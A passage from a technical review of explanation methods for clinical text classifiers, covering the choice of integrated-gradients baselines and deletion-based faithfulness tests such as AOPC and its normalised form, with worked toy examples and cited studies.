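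Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by a feature's distance from the baseline, so a feature whose value equals the baseline gets no importance. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor stand-in for a missing measurement. If zero is the baseline and a patient really did have that level, integrated gradients would give it no importance. The paper shows the same problem in photographs, where a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero even if they make up the main object. A token whose embedding is very close to the baseline will tend to get a low score for the same reason.

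The second blank is the padding token, which software adds to short texts so that all the texts in a batch have equal length. Models normally skip padding, so a text made only of padding may be as unlike their training data as a row of zeros. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to that of a real word.

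Enguehard prefers the mask token, the placeholder that models such as BERT learn to fill in during their initial training. Because it replaces random words in that training, it should ideally be as close to one word as to any other. This argument is reasonable, but the initial training masks only part of each sentence, while the baseline masks all of it. A classifier later trained on complete notes may also have gone through many training steps without a mask token.

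One way around this is to train the model on inputs with hidden tokens. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens hidden. They argue that it therefore has a learned representation of "no information at this position". In clinical use, no information would still differ from no disease. A model given an empty note may predict whatever was common in its training data, which would be serious illness if the data came from an intensive care unit.

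### What models output for a blank

Developers can check whether a blank baseline is neutral by running the model on it. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) did this for baselines of different lengths in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*.

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
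| Output for padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

From 25 tokens on, the model's output is close to zero for the mask baseline but not for the padding baseline. If these outputs are log odds, 100 mask tokens correspond to a probability of about 52% and 100 padding tokens to about 75%, which means the model would lean strongly towards one label without any words as input. At a length of one token, neither baseline gives an output close to zero, and many clinical notes are far longer than 100 tokens.

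The ranking doesn't carry over to every model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared four baselines on a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is. Zeros gave the lowest output at almost every length. Masks gave a steady but higher output. Padding and the average embedding gave high outputs for long texts, with the average embedding highest of all. A developer therefore has to measure each baseline's output on their own model, at the length of the notes it will classify.

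It is also unclear which output a clinical developer should treat as neutral. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, which would be an alarming risk of death for most patients. A probability near zero would suit a display that explains the whole risk, while the ward's average risk would suit one that explains why this patient is worse off than others. The advice to look for an output near zero doesn't establish which of these the clinician needs.

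### From the blank to the word

Integrated gradients also uses the points between the baseline and the note, so choosing a sensible baseline solves only part of the problem. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far these points lie from the nearest real word. The average distance was 0.344 for DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on sentences from film reviews. Their alternative picks a real word near the current point, adjusts the numbers that represent it so that the path never doubles back, and repeats this until it reaches the baseline. This cut the average distance to 0.229.

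With a padding baseline, the path through real words also improved comprehensiveness, the drop in predicted probability after the top-scoring words are removed, from 0.248 with plain integrated gradients to 0.310. When Enguehard switched the baseline to mask tokens on the same task, plain integrated gradients reached 0.445 and the path through real words reached 0.384, so changing the baseline had improved plain integrated gradients more than changing the path had.

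The choice of baseline affects how much credit Sinha Roy and Kundu's method deserves. Their method starts from mask tokens, spaces points evenly along the straight line to the input, and looks for a real word near each point. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 on this task, compared with 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. But Sanyal and Ren obtained the same 0.248 with a padding baseline, so the comparison seems to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard used a straight line and mask tokens and obtained 0.445, which is higher than both.

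A path made up only of real words can still pass through unrealistic texts. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which deals with genetic data, points out that each value on such a path can be valid while the combination is one that nobody has observed. In a clinical note, the halfway point might be a string of real medical words that no doctor would write together.

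Enguehard's method, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask token to its actual embedding while keeping the rest of the text fixed. Before a final rescaling, a word's total equals the change in output from masking that word alone, which two runs of the model would give without any gradients. In the toy classifier for "no pneumonia", if the mask is treated as an absent word, the totals are the deletion effects, +0.10 and −0.70. They don't add up to the difference in output between the note and a blank text.

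The choice of baseline should matter less because most of the text stays in place. For DistilBERT on full-length film reviews, switching from padding to mask tokens raised the comprehensiveness of plain integrated gradients from 0.186 to 0.534, while that of the sequential version fell only from 0.585 to 0.564. Enguehard concludes that the method is robust to this choice, but the results for RoBERTa on the same reviews support this less clearly, with the sequential version rising from 0.291 to 0.404. The sequential version's computing time also grows with the number of words. Copied text is probably a bigger problem in hospitals, because masking one copy of a repeated diagnosis may not change the prediction, so every copy could score near zero.

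### The average patient

Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, replace the blank with the mean input embedding of the validation set. They reason that this keeps the path closer to typical patient records than an arbitrary blank would. They tested this on models that predict new cases of heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and early death in a cohort called MDC. The models took sequences of medical codes, not free text.

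On these tasks, the validation-mean baseline gave higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency, which is the change in the prediction when only the top-scoring tokens remain. Both changes are improvements, and they are good evidence that the baseline helps to find influential codes in records of this kind. Somebody would have to repeat the test on clinical notes, because words in notes, unlike diagnosis codes, can be negated and can have more than one meaning.

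Amirahmadi and colleagues also wanted shorter lists of important codes. They measure this with a group-sparsity quantity,

$$\sum_i\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij}^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the tokens and $j$ over the numbers in each token's embedding. It is smaller when fewer tokens carry large scores, although it also falls if all the scores shrink. Their method keeps the straight line but changes the speed along it: at time $t$ the path has covered a fraction $t^\theta$ of the distance, and the software picks the $\theta$ that makes the quantity smallest for each patient. This lowered it by 9–18%, with a negligible effect on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

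The exact value of an integral along a fixed line doesn't depend on the speed of travel along it. The reduction must therefore come from using a limited number of steps, or from weighting those steps in a way that departs from the original formula. A cleaner display may still be useful, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on fewer codes than the cluttered display suggested.

Using the validation mean as the baseline hides much of the effect of words that are typical of the validation patients. In the stent example, it hid most of the effect of the word with the largest weight. This baseline is useful to a doctor who wants to know what is unusual about one patient, but less useful to a hospital that wants to know what the model relies on. If nearly every note contains the same templated phrase, and the model uses it, a comparison with the average note could make the phrase look unimportant.

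In the stent example, an average of 0.9 means that 90% of the notes contain "stent", but averages are harder to interpret in a transformer. An average embedding mixes the vectors of many different tokens and need not correspond to any of them. The midpoint between the embeddings of "fever" and "afebrile" doesn't have to mean "slight fever" or anything else. A point near the average may also be far from any real text, because the centre of a set of points can be empty, as it is for points arranged in a ring.

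A hospital that buys the classifier also has to decide whether to use its own average or the developer's as the baseline. If it uses its own, its displays will differ from the developer's even for identical notes. The developer's average would instead compare the hospital's patients with patients from elsewhere. Either choice could be right, but the display would have to show which average was used.

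### A set of real notes

Another option is to compare the note with many real ones and average the scores. SHAP can do this with a sample of background data, although a SHAP display of a note usually relies on mask symbols instead. The counterpart for integrated gradients is expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues describe. In the notation used for integrated gradients, with baselines $x'$ drawn from a collection $D$, it is

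$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x;x')\bigr]$$

Averaging the notes first gives the same answer as averaging the scores afterwards if the model is linear, but not always otherwise. The answers differ for the toy pneumonia classifier, $f=0.10+0.8p-0.7np$. Suppose the background is two notes, one with "pneumonia" but not "no", and one with "no" but not "pneumonia". The note to explain is again "no pneumonia", for which the classifier outputs 0.20.

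| Baseline | Output at the baseline | "pneumonia" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.10 | +0.45 | −0.35 |
| Average of the two notes | 0.325 | +0.14 | −0.26 |
| Each note separately, scores averaged | 0.50 (mean) | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Only the note with "pneumonia" | 0.90 | 0 | −0.70 |

"Pneumonia" gets the largest score when the baseline is the empty text, while "no" gets the largest score with the other three baselines. A clinician might find the last row most natural, since it explains why the output is lower than for a patient who does have pneumonia and attributes the whole difference to "no".

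Using real notes as baselines avoids the problem of an average that matches no text, but Sturmfels and colleagues wonder whether this only postpones the difficulty, because the developer must now choose a collection of notes instead of a single baseline. Baselines drawn from all discharge summaries, all kidney-stone patients and all patients with short stays would give three different sets of scores. In free text, the fortieth word of one note also has no natural counterpart in another, so a path between the notes might turn "stone" into "daughter" only because the two words share a position.

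### Baselines in recent clinical studies

Zero vectors are still used as baselines, seven years after Kemp and colleagues applied them to discharge summaries. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) use them in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* to explain predictions about asthma and other conditions. Their model represents a laboratory result as the sum of two embeddings, one for the test and one for the range its value falls in, and the attribution score covers that sum. A high score for a blood test therefore can't show whether the result mattered or only the fact that someone ordered the test.

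*BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) predicts alcohol and substance use disorders in patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Its baseline replaces every code with padding but keeps the order and dates of the visits. This isolates the effect of the codes, which makes sense for comparing one code with another. But if frequent visits alone raise the predicted risk, that effect is already in the baseline and is not attributed to any code.

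*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) tests two baselines on intensive-care measurements. The score reflects that a measurement exists when the baseline is a zero embedding, and how far the value is from typical when the baseline is the median for that variable. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, instead keeps two baselines, a flat signal and random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, to check whether the explanations are stable.

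| Study | Input | Baseline | What a score compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Coded records | Zero embeddings | An event, including any test value, with a blank |
| Lee and colleagues | Coded records | Padding, with visit times kept | A code with a blank on the same date |
| Amirahmadi and colleagues | Coded records | Validation mean | A code with the average embedding |
| *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* | Intensive-care measurements | Median of each variable | A value with a typical value |
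| *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods* | Brain recordings | Flat signal and noise | A signal with silence, or with an unstructured signal |

All five studies in the table use integrated gradients, but their baselines differ, so "important" means something different in each. Differences between their lists of top features partly reflect the baselines. None of the five used free text, so they offer hospitals little direct guidance about clinical notes.

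### Is it circular to choose the baseline by its test score?

The intensive-care study used the median as its baseline because it gave better faithfulness results for each method. Choosing a baseline this way is common, but the two baselines measure different things. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect that a patient is in danger. If the result is typical, the median baseline gives it a score near zero, even if the presence of the test raised the predicted risk. Better faithfulness results for the median don't make the presence of the test less relevant to the prediction.

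Deletion tests can also be circular in a more literal sense, because they have to replace the deleted words with something, and that replacement is itself a baseline. In one of their tests, Sanyal and Ren replace the top-scoring words with padding and record the change in log probability. Padding is also the baseline for their scores, and a test that uses padding favors methods that measure importance relative to it.

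Enguehard's results suggest that the test's choice of replacement token matters. They include gradient times input, a simple method that uses neither padding nor mask tokens, so its scores should be the same whichever token the other methods use. For BERT on one set of film reviews, its comprehensiveness (0.143) and sufficiency (0.438) are identical in the padding and mask results, but its log-odds score is −0.806 in the padding results and −0.438 in the mask results. The most likely explanation is that the test's replacement token changed along with the baseline. If so, some of the apparent benefit of a baseline on the log-odds test could come from the change in the test.

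A deletion test is still a fair way to choose among baselines if a developer has already decided to look for words whose removal changes the output. The test should preferably use notes that played no part in the choice. It can't show whether a clinician needs a comparison with a blank, an average or a healthy note.

Tests also disagree about which baseline is best. Aghababaei and colleagues found that mask tokens did slightly but consistently worse than zeros, padding or the mean on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which contradicts Enguehard's advice. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of baseline with four attribution methods on five tabular datasets and found that none was best in every case. Averages over training data generally did well. Uniform random values, and the input as far as possible from the one being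 explained, often failed to beat a random ranking of the features. Some baselines are therefore probably bad, and the choice among the decent ones depends on the data and the question.

### A healthy patient for comparison

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue for choosing a baseline on medical grounds. They work with medical images and pressure recordings, where disease can show up as a missing signal. In some disorders of the oesophagus, the recording lacks the normal waves of pressure. A baseline of zeros also has no waves, so it matches the diseased recording where the two should differ most, and the affected region gets almost no score.

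Geiger and colleagues propose three conditions for a good baseline. The model's output for the disease should be near neutral, the baseline should be a clinically plausible case, and it should be as close as possible to the actual patient. A baseline that meets these conditions is a healthy version of the same patient, which they produce with generative models. On three medical datasets, these baselines gave more faithful and more medically relevant scores than zeros, blurring, noise or a sample of 50 training cases. One of their two generators works without guidance from the classifier, which reduces the risk that the baseline just depends on the classifier's quirks.

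In clinical notes, the absence of something can be as important as its presence. "No urine output" and "absent breath sounds" are urgent findings, while a note that doesn't mention urine may just be brief. If the baseline replaces "no" with a blank, the attribution measures whatever effect the word has on the model in that context. A baseline that describes a healthy patient, such as "normal urine output", compares "no" with "normal" instead, which is closer to the comparison a doctor would make.

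Writing the healthy version is harder for a whole note than for one sentence. Removing a diagnosis changes the number of words, so the two texts no longer line up word for word. The writer also has to remove signs of the diagnosis elsewhere in the note, such as antibiotics. For an outcome like length of stay, there may be no single healthy version. The urologist could compare the patient with someone who has no stone, someone with a smaller stone, or the same person with a relative at home to help, and each comparison would highlight different words.

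The healthy baseline can also hide words that the model uses. Geiger and colleagues prove that, with a perfect healthy counterpart, every unchanged part of the input gets a score of zero, however much the model uses it. This follows from the formula, since the distance from the baseline is zero for those parts. If a ward's name appears in both versions of a note, it will stay uncoloured even if the classifier treats patients from that ward as high-risk.

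## Do the highest-scoring words drive the model's output?

The claim that the output depends on the highlighted words is the easiest of the four to check. If a urologist doubts that "cystoscopy" raised the predicted probability of a long stay to 0.8, a developer can delete the word and run the model again. Researchers have developed a set of standard tests based on this idea. On medical text, the results so far support the claim for the first few words in a ranking, but much less for the rest. The results are hard to interpret, though, because a correct explanation can get a mediocre score and two quite different explanations can get the same score.

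### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test masks or removes tokens from the whole note, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and records how the model's output changes. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with masked text and restores the highest-scoring tokens, which should make the output rise.

The usual summary of a deletion test is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it as

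$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x)-f(p(x,r_{1:i}))\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the full note, $N$ is the number of tokens, $r$ is the order of deletion, and $p(x,r_{1:i})$ is the note without the first $i$ tokens in that order. Each term is the total drop after $i$ deletions, and AOPC is the average of these drops. Two measures use the same formula with different orders:

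$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}=\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,\mathrm{rank}(e))$$

$$\mathrm{Sufficiency}=\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,\mathrm{rank}(-e))$$

The symbol $e$ stands for the attribution scores, and $\mathrm{rank}(e)$ lists the tokens from highest score to lowest. Comprehensiveness should be high because the important tokens are removed first. Sufficiency should be low because the unimportant tokens are removed first, and the output should barely change while the important ones remain.

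These measures use only how the scores rank the tokens. A method that gives "sepsis" 0.40 and "fever" 0.39 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.40 and 0.01. A good AOPC is therefore no evidence that the sizes of the scores are right, but those sizes are what a clinician sees when one word is shaded deep red and another pale pink.

A drop in the output also means little without a baseline, since deleting any ten words might lower it. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) counts an explanation as faithful only if masking its top tokens reduces the model's performance more than masking random tokens does.

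### Correct scores can earn 0.75 or 0.90

Edin and colleagues show with two small models that AOPC depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Each model takes four features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.0x_1+0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Each feature's correct attribution score is its weight, so the scores don't need to be estimated. Deleting the features in order of these scores lowers the output as follows.

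| Features deleted | Drop in $f_1$ | Drop in $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average (comprehensiveness) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are fully correct, but the second scores better because most of $f_2$'s output comes from one feature. Its sufficiency score is also better, at 0.35 compared with 0.50 for the first.

A wrong explanation of $f_2$ can even have the same AOPC as the correct explanation of $f_1$. Suppose a method ranks $x_4$ ahead of $x_3$, and $x_1$, which the model ignores, ahead of $x_2$. The drops are then 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, which again average 0.75. A hospital that compared the two classifiers by AOPC would conclude that their explanations were equally good.

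The highest possible AOPC also depends on how the model combines features. Edin and colleagues describe a third model that outputs 0.7 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, plus 0.3 if either $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. Deleting $x_1$ changes nothing while $x_2$ remains, so no order of deletion can score above 0.60. If the model instead needs both members of each pair, one deletion removes the pair's whole contribution, and the best possible score is 0.925. Both patterns are likely in clinical notes. A diagnosis pasted into two places may follow the first, and "chronic kidney disease" may follow the second. A method could therefore get a low AOPC on notes with a lot of copied text even if it ranks the words as well as possible.

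The proposed repair is to rescale AOPC by its limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that any deletion order can produce for that model and input. For $f_1$ they are 0.50 and 0.75, and for $f_2$ they are 0.35 and 0.90. The correct scores now have a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 on both models, the wrong ranking of $f_2$ scores 0.73, and a random order averages 0.5 on either model.

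Normalising AOPC by each model's limits makes scores comparable between models and lets a single score be interpreted on its own. Edin and colleagues computed these limits for language models on short Yelp reviews and found a maximum of around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. An AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Across five datasets of general text, normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the attribution methods within a model. Raw AOPC is therefore probably good enough for choosing between SHAP and integrated gradients on one classifier. It is a bad way to choose between classifiers, although Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had used it to compare models.

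Normalisation takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so the method uses a search that keeps the few most promising partial orders. When it kept five, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a high-end graphics card. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so a 4,096-token note would need 64 times as many. Keeping five partial orders was enough for most datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000.

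Even a perfect normalised score doesn't show how the model uses the words. The two toy models for "no pneumonia" give the words the same attribution scores, with "pneumonia" ranked first, but only one of them handles negation. When a deletion test removes "pneumonia" first, comprehensiveness is 0.10 for the model that handles negation and 0.275 for the one that doesn't, so the cruder model's explanation gets the better raw AOPC. After normalisation both explanations score 1, because removing "pneumonia" first is the best order for either model, and the test no longer separates the two models.

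### How many of the highlighted words matter?

AOPC can be high on long notes even when the explanation ranks an important word too low. Suppose that a classifier's output depends on one word in a 500-word summary, and deleting that word lowers the output by 1. If the word ranks first, the comprehensiveness is 1. If 25 irrelevant words rank above it, the comprehensiveness is still 0.95, because the output is lower for 475 of the 500 deletion steps. Despite this high score, a display that coloured the top ten words would leave out the only one that affected the output.

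Miok and colleagues avoided this by testing only the ten words that LIME ranked highest in 20 of their kidney-stone discharge summaries. They removed these words one at a time and tracked the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. Removing the first one or two words typically caused a sharp drop, but after the third or fourth, the probability barely changed. Removing randomly chosen words produced a more gradual decline.

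This is decent evidence that LIME finds a few words that the model responds to. The flat part is harder to interpret. Miok and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked words contribute little, which may be right, but each of those words was tested only after the stronger ones had been removed. If removing the top two words had already reduced the prediction to chance, removing the fifth could change little, even though it might have mattered in the original note. Testing each word alone as well would help to separate these possibilities. In either case, a clinician who treats ten highlighted words as ten reasons for the prediction is probably reading too much into most of them.

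Many of the highlighted words are also poor reasons for a classification. When Miok and colleagues collected the top ten words from 20 summaries, the most frequent included underscores, numbers, "no", "and" and "Your". Words like "pain" and "cystoscopy" became prominent only after filtering. They attribute the function words to a weakness of LIME, which gives them high scores because of their frequency or position. Another possible explanation is that the model responds to these words. "No" can reverse the meaning of a finding, and "Your" might mark the instructions to the patient at the end of the summary. If the classifier does use such words, filtering them out makes the display more plausible but less faithful. A deletion test on the function words alone could show whether a given model uses them.

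### Equal test scores for different explanations

The largest of the recent comparisons used abstracts of medical studies instead of patient notes. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) explained a BioLinkBERT classifier that predicts whether a study is methodologically rigorous. They picked 200 abstracts, 20 from each tenth of the probability range, so that the sample contained many uncertain predictions. The classifier's accuracy was 70.5% on this sample, compared with 87.9% on the full validation set. Each explainer scored all 80,901 tokens in the sample.

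Standard AOPC treats every high-ranking token as evidence for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test evidence against it too, so they used a two-sided version:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K_p+K_n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K_p}\bigl(P(x)-P(x^{(i)})\bigr)+\sum_{j=1}^{K_n}\bigl(P(x^{(j)})-P(x)\bigr)\right]$$

$P$ is the predicted probability that the study is rigorous. The first sum covers the $K_p$ tokens with positive scores, which should lower $P$ when masked, and the second covers the $K_n$ tokens with negative scores, which should raise it. The software masks the two groups separately.

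| Explainer | All tokens | Positive tokens | Negative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (partition method) | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, given token positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, given the tokens as well | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

SHAP and integrated gradients are practically tied overall, but their scores for individual tokens have a Pearson correlation of only 0.367, so one method's scores account for about 13% of the variation in the other's. The rank correlation is 0.275.

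Part of this disagreement probably doesn't matter much. Most of the 80,901 tokens likely have scores near zero, where their order is close to noise, and a deletion test depends mainly on the tokens near the top. When Zhou and colleagues added up the scores of words that occurred at least ten times, both methods ranked study-design terms such as "cohort" and "blind" near the top. SHAP also scored tokens in coarse groups. With only 86 masked texts for a 512-token abstract, the software can form at most about 43 groups, averaging about 12 tokens that share one score equally. Integrated gradients scores each token separately.

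Even so, two AOPC scores of 0.22 don't help someone choose which explanation to display for one abstract. Deletion tests measure how the output changes as words are removed in a particular order, and many orders can produce nearly the same average. If a note contains "sepsis" twice and either copy is enough for the model, an explanation that ranks the first copy highest will get the same AOPC as one that ranks the second highest. Both orders are equally good at lowering the output as words are removed one after another, so neither is the only explanation of the output.

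One of the nine explanations that Madsen and colleagues compare is a search for the order of deletion with the highest AOPC. The search was too slow for the long hospital notes in their collection, but elsewhere it usually does best. This is nearly guaranteed, because the search optimises the same quantity that the test measures. Edin and colleagues cite critics who argue on similar grounds that these tests are themselves attribution methods, and that a good result may just mean that two methods resemble each other. That seems a fair objection to treating AOPC as a measure of truth, though a developer who only wants to know which words to delete can ignore it.

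GPT-4o's failure is easier to interpret. It chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's outputs, and scored each token. It masked every token on its own and then 100 to 300 combinations, so it had far more information than SHAP, which needed 86 masked texts. Its scores still had almost no correlation with those of the other methods. Masking the tokens it had marked as evidence against rigour lowered the predicted probability when it should have raised it. Reversing all the signs made the overall results worse, so GPT-4o had not simply mixed up positive and negative scores. It was also the most expensive option, at about one US dollar per abstract. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Zhou and colleagues gave it no worked examples, so their result is weak evidence about the much stronger models now available.

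### When the correct explanation is known

For most classifiers, nobody knows the correct scores, but simple models are an exception. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained several models to predict death in hospital from simulated admission notes. One was a logistic regression, which multiplies a number for each word by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so they could read each word's true contribution directly.

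For one patient, SHAP's list of the most important words was almost identical to the model's own list, with one word missing and one extra. LIME's list shared only two words with the model's, "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive"). A second interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine, showed a similar pattern. This supports SHAP, but logistic regression is an easy test because it has none of the interactions that make transformers hard to explain.

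Naylor and colleagues then tested the explanations using infidelity, which measures how poorly the attribution scores account for the change in output when random noise is added to the model's numerical input. They also replaced a few words with similar ones and measured local Lipschitz, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Lower local Lipschitz values mean a more stable explanation.

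| Explanation | Infidelity | Local Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, true contributions | 0.00192 | 1.84 |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 0.00184 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 0.00195 | 1.08 |
| Boosting machine, true contributions | 0.00359 | 2.10 |
| Boosting machine, SHAP | 0.00333 | 0.40 |
| Boosting machine, LIME | 0.00348 | 0.67 |

The true contributions never score best. They have the worst infidelity of the three for the boosting machine and are the least stable for both models. LIME has almost the same infidelity as the true contributions, even though it missed nearly all the important words for the example patient. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result surprising and suggest that researchers look for better ways to apply the measure to text.

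This result is the most direct evidence from clinical notes that a perturbation test can rank a correct explanation below an incorrect one, although infidelity isn't a deletion test and one patient's list of words can't represent the whole sample. It is also a reason to be careful about favoring an explanation method for its stability. An explanation that hardly changes when the wording changes may hide real changes in what the model does.

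### The dementia classifier and its highlights

Of the three 2026 studies, the one on dementia transcripts has the clearest example of a model that predicts accurately but whose highlighted words fail the test. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared three versions of BERT, each trained five times from different random starting points, on 48 spoken picture descriptions. The first version gets the transcript in a prompt that ends with a statement about the patient's diagnosis, and it fills in a blank with a word such as "healthy" or "dementia". The second gets only the transcript and predicts with an ordinary classification layer. The third gets the same prompt as the first but predicts with the classification layer.

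The prompt-based model had the highest accuracy, 82.9% compared with 80.8% for each of the others, a difference of five decisions out of 240. The transcript-only model had the higher AUROC, 0.891 against 0.876, so the prompt-based model's advantage is modest.

The faithfulness tests ranked tokens by how strongly integrated gradients scored them as evidence for dementia, then masked or restored the top 5%, 20% or 50%. A positive number in the table means the probability of dementia moved in the expected direction.

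| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Deletion | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.032 |
| Prompt-based | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Transcript only | Deletion | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Transcript only | Insertion | 0.037 | 0.081 | 0.122 |
| Prompt with classification layer | Deletion | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Prompt with classification layer | Insertion | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.123 |

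In the prompt-based model, restoring the words that supposedly indicate dementia lowered the predicted probability of dementia. The third model received the same prompt and didn't show this pattern, so the wording of the prompt can't be the whole cause. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the pattern arises because the model predicts by filling in a blank, which combines information from the transcript, the prompt and the possible answers. They also found that a simple classifier recovered the diagnosis better from the model's internal numbers at the blank than from those at the position an ordinary classifier uses. The relevant information was therefore present at the blank, but the token scores didn't show which words it came from.

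Other causes are possible. The model makes its prediction at a mask token, and the tests hide words by masking them. If the tests use the same token, a masked transcript has many extra blanks like the one the model has to fill, which could disturb this model more than the others. The insertion result also depends on the starting text, which Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde describe only as an input in which the selected tokens are masked. If everything else were intact, insertion would reverse deletion and give the same numbers, so the test presumably started from a more heavily masked text. If the model gave that text a high probability of dementia, restoring almost any words would lower it, even if the attribution method had picked the right ones. Restoring random tokens would show whether this happened, but the study ranked tokens only by positive score and by absolute score.

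The ordinary classifiers did not do very well on this test either. Masking the top fifth of the words scored as evidence for dementia lowered its predicted probability by at most 0.043. The change was in the right direction, but a clinician would probably expect the strongest evidence in a transcript to have a larger effect.

### Disagreement between methods and between runs

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also applied SHAP to the prompt-based model. For the 20 words that integrated gradients had scored highest or lowest, the two methods gave the same direction for 11, where about 10 would be expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362, compared with 0.275 for the medical abstracts. Both methods gave large scores to the same kinds of words, such as the vocabulary of the picture task and conversational words like "well", but they often differed on whether a word counted for or against dementia.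 For example, "cookies", which appear in the picture, counted for dementia under integrated gradients and against it under SHAP.

Some of this disagreement comes from the models, because the integrated gradients scores were averages over five trained models, while SHAP explained only one of them. The five models differed a good deal. For "cookies", the standard deviation across models (0.191) was larger than the average score (0.113). The scores for "uh" varied much less, with an average of −0.078 and a standard deviation of 0.024. SHAP also gave "reach" a positive average and "reaching" a negative one, which is hard to interpret as evidence of how people with dementia speak.

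Variation in an explanation means different things depending on whether the model was retrained or only the explanation method was rerun. Two models trained from different starting points may use different words, in which case both explanations can be accurate, but the hospital shouldn't treat one model's highlights as a finding about the disease. If the model stays the same and only the explanation method runs again, any change in the scores is estimation error. This can happen with LIME and sampled versions of SHAP because they mask random sets of words. Miok and colleagues list this instability among LIME's problems but did not repeat their runs to measure it. A developer can measure it with little computation by running the method several times on the same note, and can use more masked copies if the top words change.

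Integrated gradients has no random sampling, so it should return the same scores every time for the same model, baseline and number of steps, but those scores aren't necessarily correct. They can also be sensitive to small edits. In the mortality study, replacing about one word in ten with a similar one gave integrated gradients on a large transformer a local Lipschitz value of 21.5, compared with 0.41 for SHAP on the logistic regression. Naylor and colleagues read this as greater sensitivity to slight changes in the input. The two values may not be directly comparable, because the models represent text differently and the Lipschitz value divides by the size of the change in that representation. The transformer's predictions may also change more in response to the edits, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

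Agreement between methods would be somewhat reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the highlighted words drive the output. SHAP and LIME, for example, both depend on masked text and could share an error as a result. When methods disagree, a hospital should at least avoid relying on a word that only one of them highlights. Showing the average of two methods would hide the disagreement, and there's no reason to think the average is closer to the truth.

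### Masked notes look like nothing in the training data

A more basic objection to deletion tests, and to every method that masks words, is that the masked text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a developer masks the twenty top-scoring words in a discharge summary and the predicted probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the model may have relied on those words, or it may have produced a fairly arbitrary output because the text had so many gaps.

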